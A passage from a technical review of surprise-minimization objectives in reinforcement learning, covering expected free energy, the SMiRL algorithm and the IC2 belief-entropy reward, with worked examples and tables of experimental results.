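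The first reply leaves some uses of the principle falsifiable, but only through the expectations they attribute to the organism. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a sympathetic account, makes a similar distinction, arguing that the principle is mathematics and cannot be falsified, although a commitment to a specific generative model can be. A researcher can measure the range of blood glucose that an animal's body defends and then predict when the animal will forage. Nobody has a comparable measurement for charity or poetry, and an expectation inferred from the behaviour adds nothing to the description of it.

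### Expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, defend the theory differently. An agent that cares about the long run should leave the room to learn about the world, even if this raises its surprise for a while, because it will predict better afterwards. Its objective is then expected free energy, which scores plans by what they will probably lead to. In the notation of *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), slightly condensed, the expected free energy of a policy $\pi$, here a planned sequence of actions, is

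$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_C(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the expected surprise of observations under $p_C(o)$, a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The agent seeks a low $G$, so it favors preferred observations and informative ones.

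In the forest example, the animal's expectations can also be treated as its preferences. The animal can stay where it is, take an unknown path, or stare into a fog. The path leads to forest, meadow, stream or darkness with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the animal will recognize the place when it arrives. In the fog, it seems to see the same four scenes with the same probabilities, whatever is really there.

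| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the forest | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Take the unknown path | 1.75 bits | 1.75 bits | 0 |
| Stare into the fog | 1.75 bits | 0 | 1.75 bits |

A plain surprise minimizer stays in the forest, while an agent that minimizes expected free energy takes the path, even though the path has more expected surprise. Slate Star Codex quotes an interview in which Friston says the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty.

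A second way of writing the formula gives the same totals:

$$G(\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H\big(p(o\mid s)\big)\big].$$

The first part, risk, is the mismatch between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observation would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. The forest has 1 bit of risk because the agent is certain it will see forest, but its preferences are spread over four scenes. The fog has no risk but 1.75 bits of ambiguity.

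Whether curiosity follows from minimizing free energy is in dispute. Seth and colleagues write that the information-seeking term arises naturally from the mathematics. But a few months earlier, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), three of the four had argued that expected free energy is not simply free energy in the future, and that the most natural extension of the original quantity discourages exploration. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston derives expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprise of an organism's "autonomous states", meaning its internal states and actions, which is different from the surprise of its observations. In the formula above, the information gain is never negative, so $G$ can never exceed the expected surprise of the observations, and a low $G$ does not limit how large that surprise can be.

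The information term also partly brings back the noisy-TV problem. If the unknown path led somewhere new at random on every visit, the animal would gain the same 1.75 bits each time without learning anything of lasting use. The term doesn't guarantee that an agent will roam, either. In a small grid world in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), agents whose only preference was to avoid running out of energy stayed mostly around one food source.

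Sun and Firestone object to the long-term defence because nobody has said how long the long term is. A terminally ill patient who takes a last trip has little time left to use the information gained, and someone who rereads a favourite poem gains hardly any information.

### Expectations that stay fixed and expectations that follow habit

Friston's reply to the dark-room objection works only if the animal's expectations do not change while it sits in the dark. As *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) notes, in simulations either the modeller defines the preferences or the agent learns them. The reply fails when an agent fits its model to its own history, as with the reward $\log p_\theta(s_{t+1})$ from the first section.

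Suppose the animal bases its expectations on a tally of what it has seen so far: four views of forest, two of meadow, one of the stream and one of darkness. These give the same probabilities as before. Now it enters the dark room and adds each new moment to the tally. After four moments, darkness is the most probable observation. After 92, darkness has a probability of 93/100 and a surprise of 0.1 bits. The surprise of seeing the forest has risen from 1 bit to 4.6, so the animal now has a reason to stay in the room.

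A fixed model keeps the KL part of average surprise in place, while a fitted one drives it toward zero, so that in the long run only the entropy counts:

| Long-run behaviour | Fixed expectations | Expectations fitted to its own history |
|---|---|---|
| Sits in the dark | 3 bits | 0 |
| Stares at the forest | 1 bit | 0 |
| Mixes all four scenes as first expected | 1.75 bits | 1.75 bits |

Under the fitted model, any steady habit becomes rewarding once the agent has kept it up for long enough, even if it harms the agent. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a case of this, in which an agent that prefers the transitions its learned world model predicts with most certainty would stay in the region where it expects least surprise. The remedy is to change a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison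 with reinforcement learning, treats this outcome as less of a problem. Its simulated agents can learn their preferences from their own outcomes, and an agent counts as successful if it learns and then maintains a consistent set of behaviours, whether or not these earn reward.

The two kinds of agent also treat disturbances differently. An animal with a fixed expectation of birdsong finds silence surprising, so it has a reason to go where the birds are. An agent with a fitted model has a reason to silence the birds if it can, because birdsong is hard to predict and the agent will soon come to expect silence.

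Real organisms probably lie somewhere between the two. Friston holds that evolution also shapes an animal's expectations, but over many generations. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that goals vary in how much evidence it takes to change them. If the forest animal had started with the same tally multiplied by a thousand, it would have needed more than 3,000 moments in the dark before darkness became less surprising than the forest.

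## SMiRL: an agent rewarded for familiar states

SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) trains an agent that bases its expectations on its own history, so in principle the agent could get used to a dark room and stay there. Berseth and colleagues released the method in December 2019 and presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. They kept the agent active by putting it in environments that disturb it whenever it does nothing.

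### How the algorithm works

One episode, such as a game of Tetris, stands for the agent's whole life. Berseth and colleagues train the agent like this:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent's history contains only the first state.
2. The agent fits a density model $p_{\theta_t}$ to its history. The parameters $\theta_t$ summarize how often each kind of state has occurred so far.
3. The policy chooses an action from the current state, the parameters $\theta_t$ and the step number $t$.
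4. The world moves to a new state, and the agent receives the reward $\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$.
5. The agent adds the new state to its history and goes back to step 2, until the episode ends.
6. The agent throws the history away. A standard learning algorithm uses the rewards to improve the policy, and a new episode begins.

The policy carries over from one episode to the next, but the record of what is familiar starts again from nothing.

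The density model can be simple. The Tetris board in these experiments has 4 columns and 10 rows, and each piece covers three squares. The model stores the probability that each square is full and treats the squares as independent. If a square near the top has been full 2 percent of the time, finding it full adds 5.6 bits of surprise, while finding it empty adds only 0.03. A square that has been full half the time adds 1 bit either way. The agent therefore does best when each square is nearly always empty or nearly always full. Since new pieces keep arriving, it can keep them that way only by completing rows, which then disappear. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) shows the model changing during a game until only the squares in the bottom row have a high probability of being full.

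For video-game pictures and robot bodies, the model fits a separate bell curve to each pixel or joint measurement. Treating pixels as independent describes a picture poorly, so Berseth and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers. They trained this network on data from all episodes, because one episode has too little, but fitted the bell curves only to the compressed pictures from the current episode.

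### Why the policy needs the model's parameters

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a problem is Markovian, meaning the present state contains everything from the past that affects the next state and reward. A reward for familiarity breaks this assumption, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards.

Suppose the state records only which of two rooms the agent is in, and after ten steps it is in the left one. In one episode it has spent nine of the ten steps there, and staying for another step earns $\log_2 0.9$, or −0.15 bits. In another episode it entered the left room for the first time on the tenth step, and staying earns $\log_2 0.1$, or −3.3 bits. A policy whose only input is the current room has the same action probabilities in both episodes.

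Giving the policy $\theta_t$ solves most of the problem. The policy also needs the step number $t$, because one more observation changes a short history more than a long one. If the agent has spent 10 percent of its history in a room, one more step there raises that share to 18 percent when the history is 10 steps long, but only to 10.1 percent when it is 1,000 steps long. With the state, the parameters and the step number, the agent has the information it needs to predict both the next reward and the next version of the model.

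A policy with this information can plan around its own changing expectations. According to Berseth, it can earn reward by going to states that are already familiar or by acting so that the states it meets later will be familiar. The second way may include entering an unfamiliar state and staying until it becomes familiar.

### What a low surprise score guarantees

Berseth and colleagues take the inequality from the first section, that average surprise is never less than entropy, apply it to each step of an episode and add up the results:

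$$\sum_t H(s_t)\ \le\ -\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the total surprise that the agent learns to reduce.

The inequality holds if the model is fixed in advance, but SMiRL's model depends on how the episode has gone so far. Suppose each episode begins in one of four sealed rooms, chosen at random, and the agent stays where it is. After a few steps the model gives that room a probability close to 1, and surprise falls toward zero. Across episodes, though, the agent's position at any given step still has 2 bits of entropy. Low surprise therefore limits how much states vary within an episode, but it can occur even when they vary widely between episodes.

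If the model is a tally that starts with equal small counts for every state, an episode's total surprise is at least the number of steps times the entropy of the states visited. The clockwise walker therefore averages at least 2 bits of surprise per step, however predictable its moves are, because the tally ignores the order of states.

### Accepting surprise now to have less of it later

Berseth and colleagues illustrate the method with a drawing of an agent exposed to changing weather. Building a house puts the agent in unfamiliar states for a while, but once the house is finished, the weather no longer affects it.

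Suppose an agent experiences 2 bits of surprise at every step it stays outdoors. Building the shelter takes three steps at 4 bits each, and living in it brings 0.2 bits per step. After $n$ steps, where $n$ is at least 3, an agent that stayed outdoors has accumulated $2n$ bits, and one that built the shelter has accumulated $12+0.2(n-3)$ bits.

| Steps so far | Total surprise outdoors | Total surprise with a shelter |
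|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 bits | 12 bits |
| 6 | 12 bits | 12.6 bits |
| 7 | 14 bits | 12.8 bits |
| 100 | 200 bits | 31.4 bits |

Building the shelter reduces total surprise only if the episode lasts at least seven steps. An agent whose episodes last six steps therefore never builds it, and neither does one that only compares the next step's surprise. In an endless episode, an agent that discounts future rewards builds only if it values each step's reward at more than about 81 percent of the one before. With a real SMiRL model, the surprise of being indoors would also fall over time as the agent became familiar with it.

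The shelter is a cartoon in the paper, and no agent in the experiments built one. The nearest test is HauntedHouse, a maze in which enemies chase the agent from the start. The agent sees only the area around itself. To reach a safe room that the enemies cannot enter, it has to go down hallways and through randomly placed doors. On the way it meets more unfamiliar states than it would by staying near the start, so escaping improves its reward only later. Finding an existing refuge is an easier problem than building one.

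### What the agents learned

The main experiments cover a puzzle game, two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the maze, and a simulated humanoid robot that moves in a vertical plane. The last column gives the number of independent training runs.

| Task | What disturbs the agent | Measure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | New pieces keep arriving | Rows cleared and games lost | 6 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | Monsters throw fireballs | Hits taken | 6 |
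| DefendTheLine (Doom) | Monsters approach and attack | Survival time | 6 |
| Cliff | The robot starts at the edge, moving forward | Episodes with a fall | 12 |
| Treadmill | The belt carries the robot backwards | Episodes with a fall | 12 |
| Pedestal | Random pushes and thrown boxes | Episodes with a fall | 12 |
| HauntedHouse | Enemies chase the agent | Escape to the safe room | Not stated |

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with agents trained on the task's own reward or on one of two novelty bonuses. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards transitions the agent fails to predict. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of a second, fixed network, and rewards states where the copy is still inaccurate, which tend to be new.

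After 2,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played Tetris almost perfectly. It lost no games and did about as well as an agent trained on the game's score. The ICM agent got worse with training because it piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

In TakeCover, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs, whose explosions fill the screen with unusual images. In DefendTheLine, where the player can shoot approaching monsters, the agent lowered its state entropy far more than in Tetris.

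The robot at the cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, which greatly reduced its falls. On the treadmill, it jumped forward, which kept it on the belt longer. The pedestal was a harder test of control because no single pose withstands every push and thrown box, so the robot had to keep reacting. It learned to stay on top reliably. In the first two tasks, the ICM agent instead jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, which gave it a large variety of falls.

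The novelty-seeking agents were a weak baseline because the researchers chose environments where falling, losing and being hit all produce variety. The Tetris comparison with an agent trained on the score is better evidence that an agent can learn a complete skill from SMiRL's reward. But that skill matches the designer's goal only because keeping the board orderly is also how to win at Tetris.

The set-up also prevents agents from avoiding surprise by ending their episodes early. With discrete states, as in Tetris, every reward is zero or negative because no probability exceeds 1, so an agent that could end its episode might learn to lose as fast as possible. In the shelter example, stopping after one step outdoors gives a total surprise of 2 bits, compared with 31.4 bits for a long life indoors. Berseth and colleagues prevent this with episodes of fixed length, a "god mode" in which injuries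 do not kill the player, and soft resets that restart the world without ending the episode. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the reward alone did not give the agents a reason to stay alive.

### Novelty over a lifetime, familiarity within an episode

An agent can learn that a safe room is worth reaching only if it gets there during training. Berseth and colleagues write that the SMiRL reward encourages exploration no more than any other reward does, although a trained policy may search its surroundings because searching has led to reward before. In the shelter example, an untrained agent that picks at random among five actions, only one of which continues building, would complete the three steps on average once in 125 attempts.

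For this reason, SMiRL needed a novelty bonus in HauntedHouse. On the treadmill, SMiRL alone learned to jump forward, but it did better with ICM added.

Adding a reward for novelty to a reward for familiarity looks self-defeating, and it would be if both used the same record of the past. With equal weights they would cancel exactly. But a novelty bonus usually depends on everything the agent has met in training, while SMiRL's model covers only the current episode. Let $S$ be the agent's state at a random moment of its training and $E$ the episode that moment belongs to. Then

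$$H(S)=H(S\mid E)+I(S;E).$$

The left side is the variety of states the agent visits over all of its training. The first term on the right is the average variety within an episode, and the second measures how much the episodes differ from one another. A novelty bonus raises the total and SMiRL lowers the within-episode term, so an agent can satisfy both by doing something different in each episode and keeping to it until the episode ends.

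Suppose a house has eight rooms. If the agent settles in a different room each episode, its lifetime variety is 3 bits, ignoring the steps it takes to get there, and its variety within each episode is close to 0. If it tours all eight rooms in every episode, its lifetime variety is also 3 bits, but SMiRL penalizes all of it because it occurs within episodes.

The balance also shifts during training. Early on, nearly everything is new, so the bonus leads the agent down hallways it would otherwise avoid. Once those hallways are familiar, the bonus shrinks, while the safe room still lowers surprise in every new episode. However, an ICM bonus remains vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem.

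Another reason the two rewards are compatible, according to Berseth, is that ICM concerns transitions while SMiRL concerns states. A robot can therefore try movements whose results it cannot yet predict while staying within a familiar range of upright poses. This probably matters on the treadmill, where the robot needs new ways of moving to stay in place.

### What the entropy gap predicts

Berseth and colleagues try to predict whether a world is unstable enough for surprise minimization by using the entropy gap, the sum of two entropy differences tabulated in the first section. By this measure, an agent should learn more from surprise minimization in Tetris (−10.4) and DefendTheLine (−43.4), and more from novelty seeking in the Atari game Berzerk (+14.3).

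The numbers support only rough comparisons. They are averages of three training runs and depend on how the researchers describe the state. If the description included every pixel twice, the entropy would double under a model that treats pixels as independent, so the numbers don't show that DefendTheLine is four times as unstable as Tetris. For TakeCover, the gap is −8.5 in the paper's main results but −6.1 when calculated from the raw entropies in its appendix. A designer also has to train both kinds of agent before measuring the gap, and by then could look directly at what they learned.

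A recent experiment supports the prediction for stable worlds more clearly than for unstable ones. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports 15 runs of SMiRL in each of two small grid worlds that Hugessen and colleagues had used: a static maze and a field of moving butterflies. During their best stretches in the maze, the SMiRL agent reached the exit in about 1 percent of episodes and an RND agent reached it in all of them.

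In the butterfly environment, SMiRL averaged 2.71 catches per episode over all of training, against 2.29 for random movement and 2.45 for a simulated agent that could not see the butterflies. The advantage is small, although SMiRL reached 3.94 in its best stretch. RND, a novelty bonus, averaged 3.26, which fits poorly with the simple view that surprise minimizers calm unstable worlds while novelty seekers just watch them. One possible explanation is that a field with fewer butterflies is also a new situation, so a novelty bonus can reward catching them too. The researchers ran the baselines with their published default settings, and better tuning might change the order.

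### Familiarity as an addition to a task

Berseth and colleagues also combined SMiRL with an ordinary task reward. In one experiment, the task reward was highest when the humanoid walked at 1 metre per second, and the familiarity reward reduced falls while it learned. They also tried starting the density model with examples of walking, so that walking was familiar from the start. These examples give the agent some expectations from outside, as the free-energy principle does, though new experience can still dilute them.

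The same idea works on a problem far from games. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), an agent controls energy prices in a simulation and receives

$$r=r_{\text{energy}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{SMiRL}}.$$

The best results came with $\alpha$ at about 0.12. Energy use was steadier throughout training than with the same learning algorithm without the familiarity reward. Because that reward favors steadiness, this mainly confirms that the agent could influence energy use.

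*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) is a less favourable case. It compared real mice with simulated ones. The real mice crossed an arena of 331 hexagonal cells to reach water while a robot hunted them and punished them with puffs of air. The simulated agents gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for being caught. They succeeded about 80 percent of the time, almost as often as the mice at 86 percent, but behaved very differently. The mice waited near the entrance in 27.7 percent of their runs, and the ordinary agents never did.

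Han and colleagues expected a reward for avoiding surprise to produce this caution, but it did not. They argue that it failed because it penalizes every surprising transition alike, including a move from danger to safety. The shelter example suggests that such a move can still increase total reward if safety lasts long enough, but these agents finished a run in about seven steps on average, which leaves little time to make up for the initial penalty.

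The experiment is also an imperfect test of SMiRL. To save computation, Han and colleagues replaced the density of past states with the error of a model that predicts the next state, so the agent had no record of which states were familiar in that episode. The paper's formula also gives improbable states a higher reward, although the text describes a penalty. If this is just a notation error, the result counts against the idea that avoiding surprise makes agents cautious, but if the program used the formula as printed, the agents were rewarded for surprise.

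### Representation and resets

Berseth and colleagues state two main limits. First, the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer represents the state. The agent with the jumping ball, for example, could ignore the ball if the state description left out its position. A model that treats pixels as independent is also biased towards large visual changes, so a harmless flickering sky adds more surprise than a small, distant danger. Learned representations can help. With the autoencoder, the agents learned faster in TakeCover and on the cliff, and moved much more successfully on the treadmill. But the compression then determines which disturbances the agent can detect.

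The other limit is that SMiRL relies on episodes that reset. A robot in a house or a program that runs for years has no natural point at which to clear its history. Someone has to choose the episode length, and the shelter example shows that this choice can decide whether the agent builds a shelter. If the history never resets, each new observation has less weight, so a permanent move to a different place would leave the agent in surprising states for a long time. Resets also let an agent practise. A SMiRL robot learns to stay on the cliff by falling off in earlier attempts, so someone has to put it back after each fall.

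The problem of representation is worse when the agent sees only part of the world. The basic method assumes that the agent observes the full state, but in the Doom tasks it observes only the picture on the screen. This did little harm in TakeCover, because the player can only step left or right and has to face the monsters. If the player could turn, it could keep the picture familiar more easily by facing a blank wall than by dodging fireballs, even though the monsters would still be there.

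## IC2: lowering uncertainty about what the agent cannot see

A SMiRL agent that can turn away from danger can easily keep its surprise low by doing so, because its reward depends only on what it sees. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the whole world, including the parts out of view. They call the method Intrinsic Control via Information Capture, or IC2. Several of them had also worked on SMiRL.

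### Why hiding works

An agent with a limited view receives an observation $o$, such as a camera picture, which depends on the state $s$ but may leave much of it out. An identity links the entropies of the two:

$$H(s)=H(o)+H(s\mid o)-H(o\mid s).$$

Here $H(s\mid o)$ is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation, and $H(o\mid s)$ is noise in the sensor. Minimizing surprise about observations lowers $H(o)$ but gives the agent no incentive to lower $H(s\mid o)$. Suppose a ball bounces among eight cells of one room, spending equal time in each, while the agent sits in an empty room next door. The agent's observation never changes, so $H(o)=0$, but the ball's position still has 3 bits of entropy.

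Friston and co-authors argued in 2010 that the entropy of an organism's sensations limits the entropy of the hidden states that cause them. According to Rhinehart and colleagues, the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations. An agent with a limited view lacks this correspondence, because many different states of a room it cannot see into produce the same observation.

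In *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite problem, in which an agent wants varied states but can measure only how varied its observations are. They prove that $H(s)\ge H(o)-H(o\mid s)$, so if the sensors are reliable, varied observations imply varied states. This helps a novelty seeker, but a surprise minimizer needs an upper limit on $H(s)$. They also state an upper limit, based on the largest singular value of the table of observation probabilities (a measure of how far the table can stretch a vector), but it cannot hold in general. If four equally likely states all look the same, $H(s)$ is 2 bits, while the stated limit is 1 bit.

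### A goat, a fence and three aims

An agent with a limited view can use its past observations and actions to compute a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world. At each step, the agent predicts how the world has changed, then corrects this prediction with the new observation using Bayes' rule. If a goat walks out of view, the agent's belief still includes the goat, but the agent becomes less and less sure where it is.

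Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate their idea with a drawing of an agent outdoors among trees, changing weather and a goat. It is an illustration, not an experiment. They use it to separate three aims:

- An agent that minimizes the entropy of its observations avoids the goat and the weather, and looks at something that does not change.
- An agent that minimizes belief entropy, its uncertainty at one moment, finds the goat and keeps track of it. It has no objection to changes it can predict.
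- An agent that minimizes latent visitation entropy, the entropy of its beliefs averaged over the episode, finds the goat and builds a fence around it. It also builds a house, where the weather changes little.

Suppose the goat moves to one of four fields at random at every step. Over a long episode, ignoring the time it takes to find the goat or build the fence, the three entropies are:

| Behaviour | Observation entropy | Belief entropy | Latent visitation entropy |
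|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at a tree | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Follows the goat | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Fences the goat in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column combines two things. If $q_t$ is the belief at step $t$ and $\bar q$ is the average belief over an episode of $T$ steps, then

$$H(\bar q)=\frac1T\sum_t H(q_t)+\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q).$$

The first sum is the average uncertainty, and the second is how much the beliefs change over the episode. The agent that looks at a tree has 2 bits of uncertainty, and its belief doesn't change. The agent that follows the goat is always certain, but its belief keeps changing. To bring the total to zero, an agent has to know where the goat is and keep it there. Once the fence is up, the agent can look away without becoming uncertain.

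In Touchette and Lloyd's feedback bound, information is a means of lowering the entropy of the world. IC2 penalizes the agent directly for its uncertainty, so the agent has a reason to gather information even before it can act on what it learns.

### Learning a model of the hidden state

The agent does not know in advance which objects exist, so it has to learn how to describe the world from pictures. Rhinehart and colleagues use a latent state-space model, which represents the hidden state by 16 variables with 16 possible values each. It works in three steps:

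1. From the previous latent state $z_{t-1}$ and the last action $a_{t-1}$, a neural network predicts the next latent state, $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
2. Another network combines this prediction with the new picture to produce the belief $q_t(z_t)$.
3. A decoder network reconstructs the picture from the latent state.

Training improves the reconstruction while keeping the belief close to the prediction. This amounts to minimizing variational free energy, the quantity from Friston's theory. Nobody specifies which variables should represent which objects.

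The belief therefore covers only what the model has learned to represent. If the model's training data include no moving particles, the model contains no uncertainty about them, and the agent has no reason to look for them. Rhinehart and colleagues use a separate exploration policy to collect better training data. They train seven versions of the prediction network and reward the exploration policy for reaching latent states on which the seven predictions differ. The control policy, which receives the IC2 reward, does not learn directly from this exploration, but it uses the improved model.

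Disagreement between models is a safer novelty reward than prediction error. As Furutanpey and Dustdar explain, models that fit the same noise come to share the same average prediction, so static on a television soon stops being rewarding. IC2 uses one policy to look for novelty so that another can learn to remove it, whereas SMiRL in HauntedHouse gave a single policy both a novelty bonus and a reward for familiarity.

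### Four rewards computed from beliefs

Rhinehart and colleagues compare four rewards. All four use the current belief $q_t$, and two also use $\bar q_t$, the average of the beliefs so far in the episode.

- **Niche creation:** $\sum_z q_t(z)\log\bar q_t(z)$. This is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs, and it is high when the current belief is familiar.
- **Certainty:** $\sum_z q_t(z)\log q_t(z)$. This is belief entropy with a minus sign.
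- **Infogain:** $\mathbb{E}_{z_{t-1}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\big]$. This is how far the new observation moves the belief away from the prediction.
- **IC2:** $-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q_t)$. This equals niche creation minus certainty.

The IC2 reward subtracts certainty, so it includes a bonus for uncertain beliefs. Rhinehart and colleagues included this bonus to encourage exploration, so that the agent might find a broader range of states to settle in. Niche creation penalizes both parts of latent visitation entropy, which are uncertainty and change in beliefs, but the bonus in IC2 cancels the penalty for uncertainty and leaves only the penalty for change.

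A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the consequence. Suppose an object jumps at random between two positions until the agent stops it. Once the average belief has settled, the rewards per step, in bits, are:

| Situation | IC2 | Niche creation | Certainty | Infogain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hides, and its belief stays at 50/50 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The agent watches the object jump | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
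| The agent has stopped the object and knows where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent wrongly believes the object is fixed in one position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The IC2 reward alone does not distinguish steady ignorance from steady knowledge, and it discourages moving from ignorance to knowledge. If the agent has spent nine steps at 50/50 and then finds and stops the object, its average belief becomes 55/45 and it earns an IC2 reward of −0.86 bits for that step. It would have earned 0 by staying ignorant. Under niche creation, the discovery also earns −0.86 bits, but staying ignorant earns −1, so the agent does better by finding the object.

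The case in the last row of the table is a problem for all these rewards, because none depends on whether a belief is true. Only training the model on real pictures can correct a confident mistake.

### What the agents did

The experiments used three kinds of environment:

- **TwoRoom** has an empty room and a busy one with moving particles. The agent can tag a particle within its view, which stops it permanently. In the small version the agent sees 3×3 cells of a 5×5 area with two particles, and in the large version it sees 5×5 cells of a 15×15 area with five. Episodes last 100 steps.
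- **OneRoomCapture3D** is a large room with a bouncing box, seen through a camera. The agent can lock the box in place when it is close, or pin it against a wall. Episodes last 150 steps.
- **DefendTheCenter** is a scenario from the game Doom. The player cannot leave its spot in a circular arena, but it can turn and shoot approaching monsters. Episodes last 500 steps.

Rhinehart and colleagues built or chose these environments because the agent sees only part of them and can affect the moving objects. For each reward, they trained three agents from different random seeds and evaluated each over 50 episodes after five million steps. They also tested a random policy and an "oracle", an expert policy with privileged information. In the room environments, the oracle followed a script that used the true positions of the objects, and in Doom, it had trained on the game's own reward.

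| Reward | Particles stopped, small TwoRoom | Particles stopped, large TwoRoom | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + infogain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Infogain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
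| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

SMiRL, which here fitted its model to image observations, did worse than random actions in every environment. In TwoRoom it often stayed in the empty room. This is strong evidence against using surprise about observations as a drive toward control when the agent can choose where to look.

The infogain agents mostly watched. In the small TwoRoom they had 55 percent of the particles in view on average, about twice as many as with random actions, but stopped none of them. In Doom the agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it near the centre of the picture. Killing the monster would have ended the new information that its unpredictable movement supplied at every step.

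The empowerment agent's reward was an estimate, from the current image, of how much the agent could influence what it would see. It also looked at the particles in the small TwoRoom more often than the random policy did, but it did not stop any of them. In Doom it killed slightly more monsters than the random policy.

IC2 was the only reward that clearly beat random actions in all four columns, and it matched the oracle in Doom. The entropy of the objects' true positions supports this result in the small TwoRoom, where the entropy was 0.22 for IC2, 1.19 for random actions, 1.52 for SMiRL and 0.13 for the oracle. The support is weaker in the large TwoRoom, where IC2 stopped more than half of the particles but the entropy of their positions was 3.13, against 3.40 for random actions and 1.02 for the oracle. IC2 closed only about a ninth of the gap between random actions and the oracle, possibly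 because the agent found many of the particles late in the episode.

Each reward had only three training runs, so small differences mean little, but the other belief-based rewards failed by large margins, which the goat scene does not predict. The agent rewarded for certainty had only about 1 percent of the particles in view in the small TwoRoom and almost none in the large one, although it should have been watching them. Niche creation, which penalizes both ignorance and change, did worse than random actions in every column.

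One explanation is that the learned model loses track of objects that are out of view. If the agent's belief leaves out the particles, an agent in the empty room is certain and undisturbed, and earns the highest reward under niche creation and certainty. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to control objects depends on a model that represents them, including how they move when out of view. They did not directly test whether losing track of objects caused the failures.

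On this explanation, the bonus for uncertain beliefs helps because it gives the agent a reason to leave the empty room. Rhinehart and colleagues similarly suggest that in Doom, the bonus made the IC2 agent look for monsters more often. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start. Because the game has no action for standing still, it then alternated between turning left and right to keep facing the area it had just cleared. The IC2 agent typically kept turning in one direction and shot the monsters it found.

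So IC2 probably succeeded for a different reason from the one the goat scene suggests. In theory, its reward allows an agent's beliefs to stay vague as long as they don't change, but in these environments an agent could rarely keep them that way while earning a bonus for meeting new uncertainty. An environment that kept the agent's beliefs vague and unchanging would test this weakness better.

Adding infogain to niche creation was another way to make the agent look around, and it gave the best results in the large TwoRoom and with the box. In Doom, however, the combined agent watched monsters and killed none, perhaps because the infogain reward outweighed the niche-creation reward. In the box environment, it tended to trap the box against the wall, where the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent, while the IC2 agent tended to freeze the box. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that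 the combined agent kept the box moving because the movement earned infogain reward.

The rewards within single episodes show the same delay as in the shelter example. The IC2 and niche-creation rewards fell as an agent approached the box to trap it, and rose only once the box was trapped.

### The Maxwell's demon analogy

Rhinehart and colleagues link control to low entropy through Maxwell's demon. In their version, gas particles bounce around a container with two compartments, and the demon opens and closes a massless door to gather them on one side. Each particle then has fewer places to be, so the entropy $S$ of the gas falls. Physicists define the Helmholtz free energy as

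$$F=U-TS,$$

where $U$ is the internal energy and $T$ the temperature. It measures the energy available for work, and it rises as $S$ falls. (It is a different quantity from the free energy in Friston's theory.) The demon does not break the second law of thermodynamics, because processing the information has a cost of its own. Rhinehart and colleagues expect an agent that lowers its latent visitation entropy to build up an equivalent of potential energy, which would give it control over its environment.

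The analogy helps explain why the agent needs information. The demon cannot sort particles without knowing where they are, and it has no reason to sort particles it does not know exist.

The demon analogy is weaker as an account of power. Gas in one compartment can push a piston, so the demon can use what it has gained. A tagged particle in TwoRoom stays in place permanently, and the agent can do nothing more with it. Tagging the particle and remembering where it is also use no energy, so nothing in the agent's score corresponds to $U$ or $T$. A demon that never looks at the gas gains nothing, but the IC2 reward gives an agent that stays ignorant the same score as one that stays informed.

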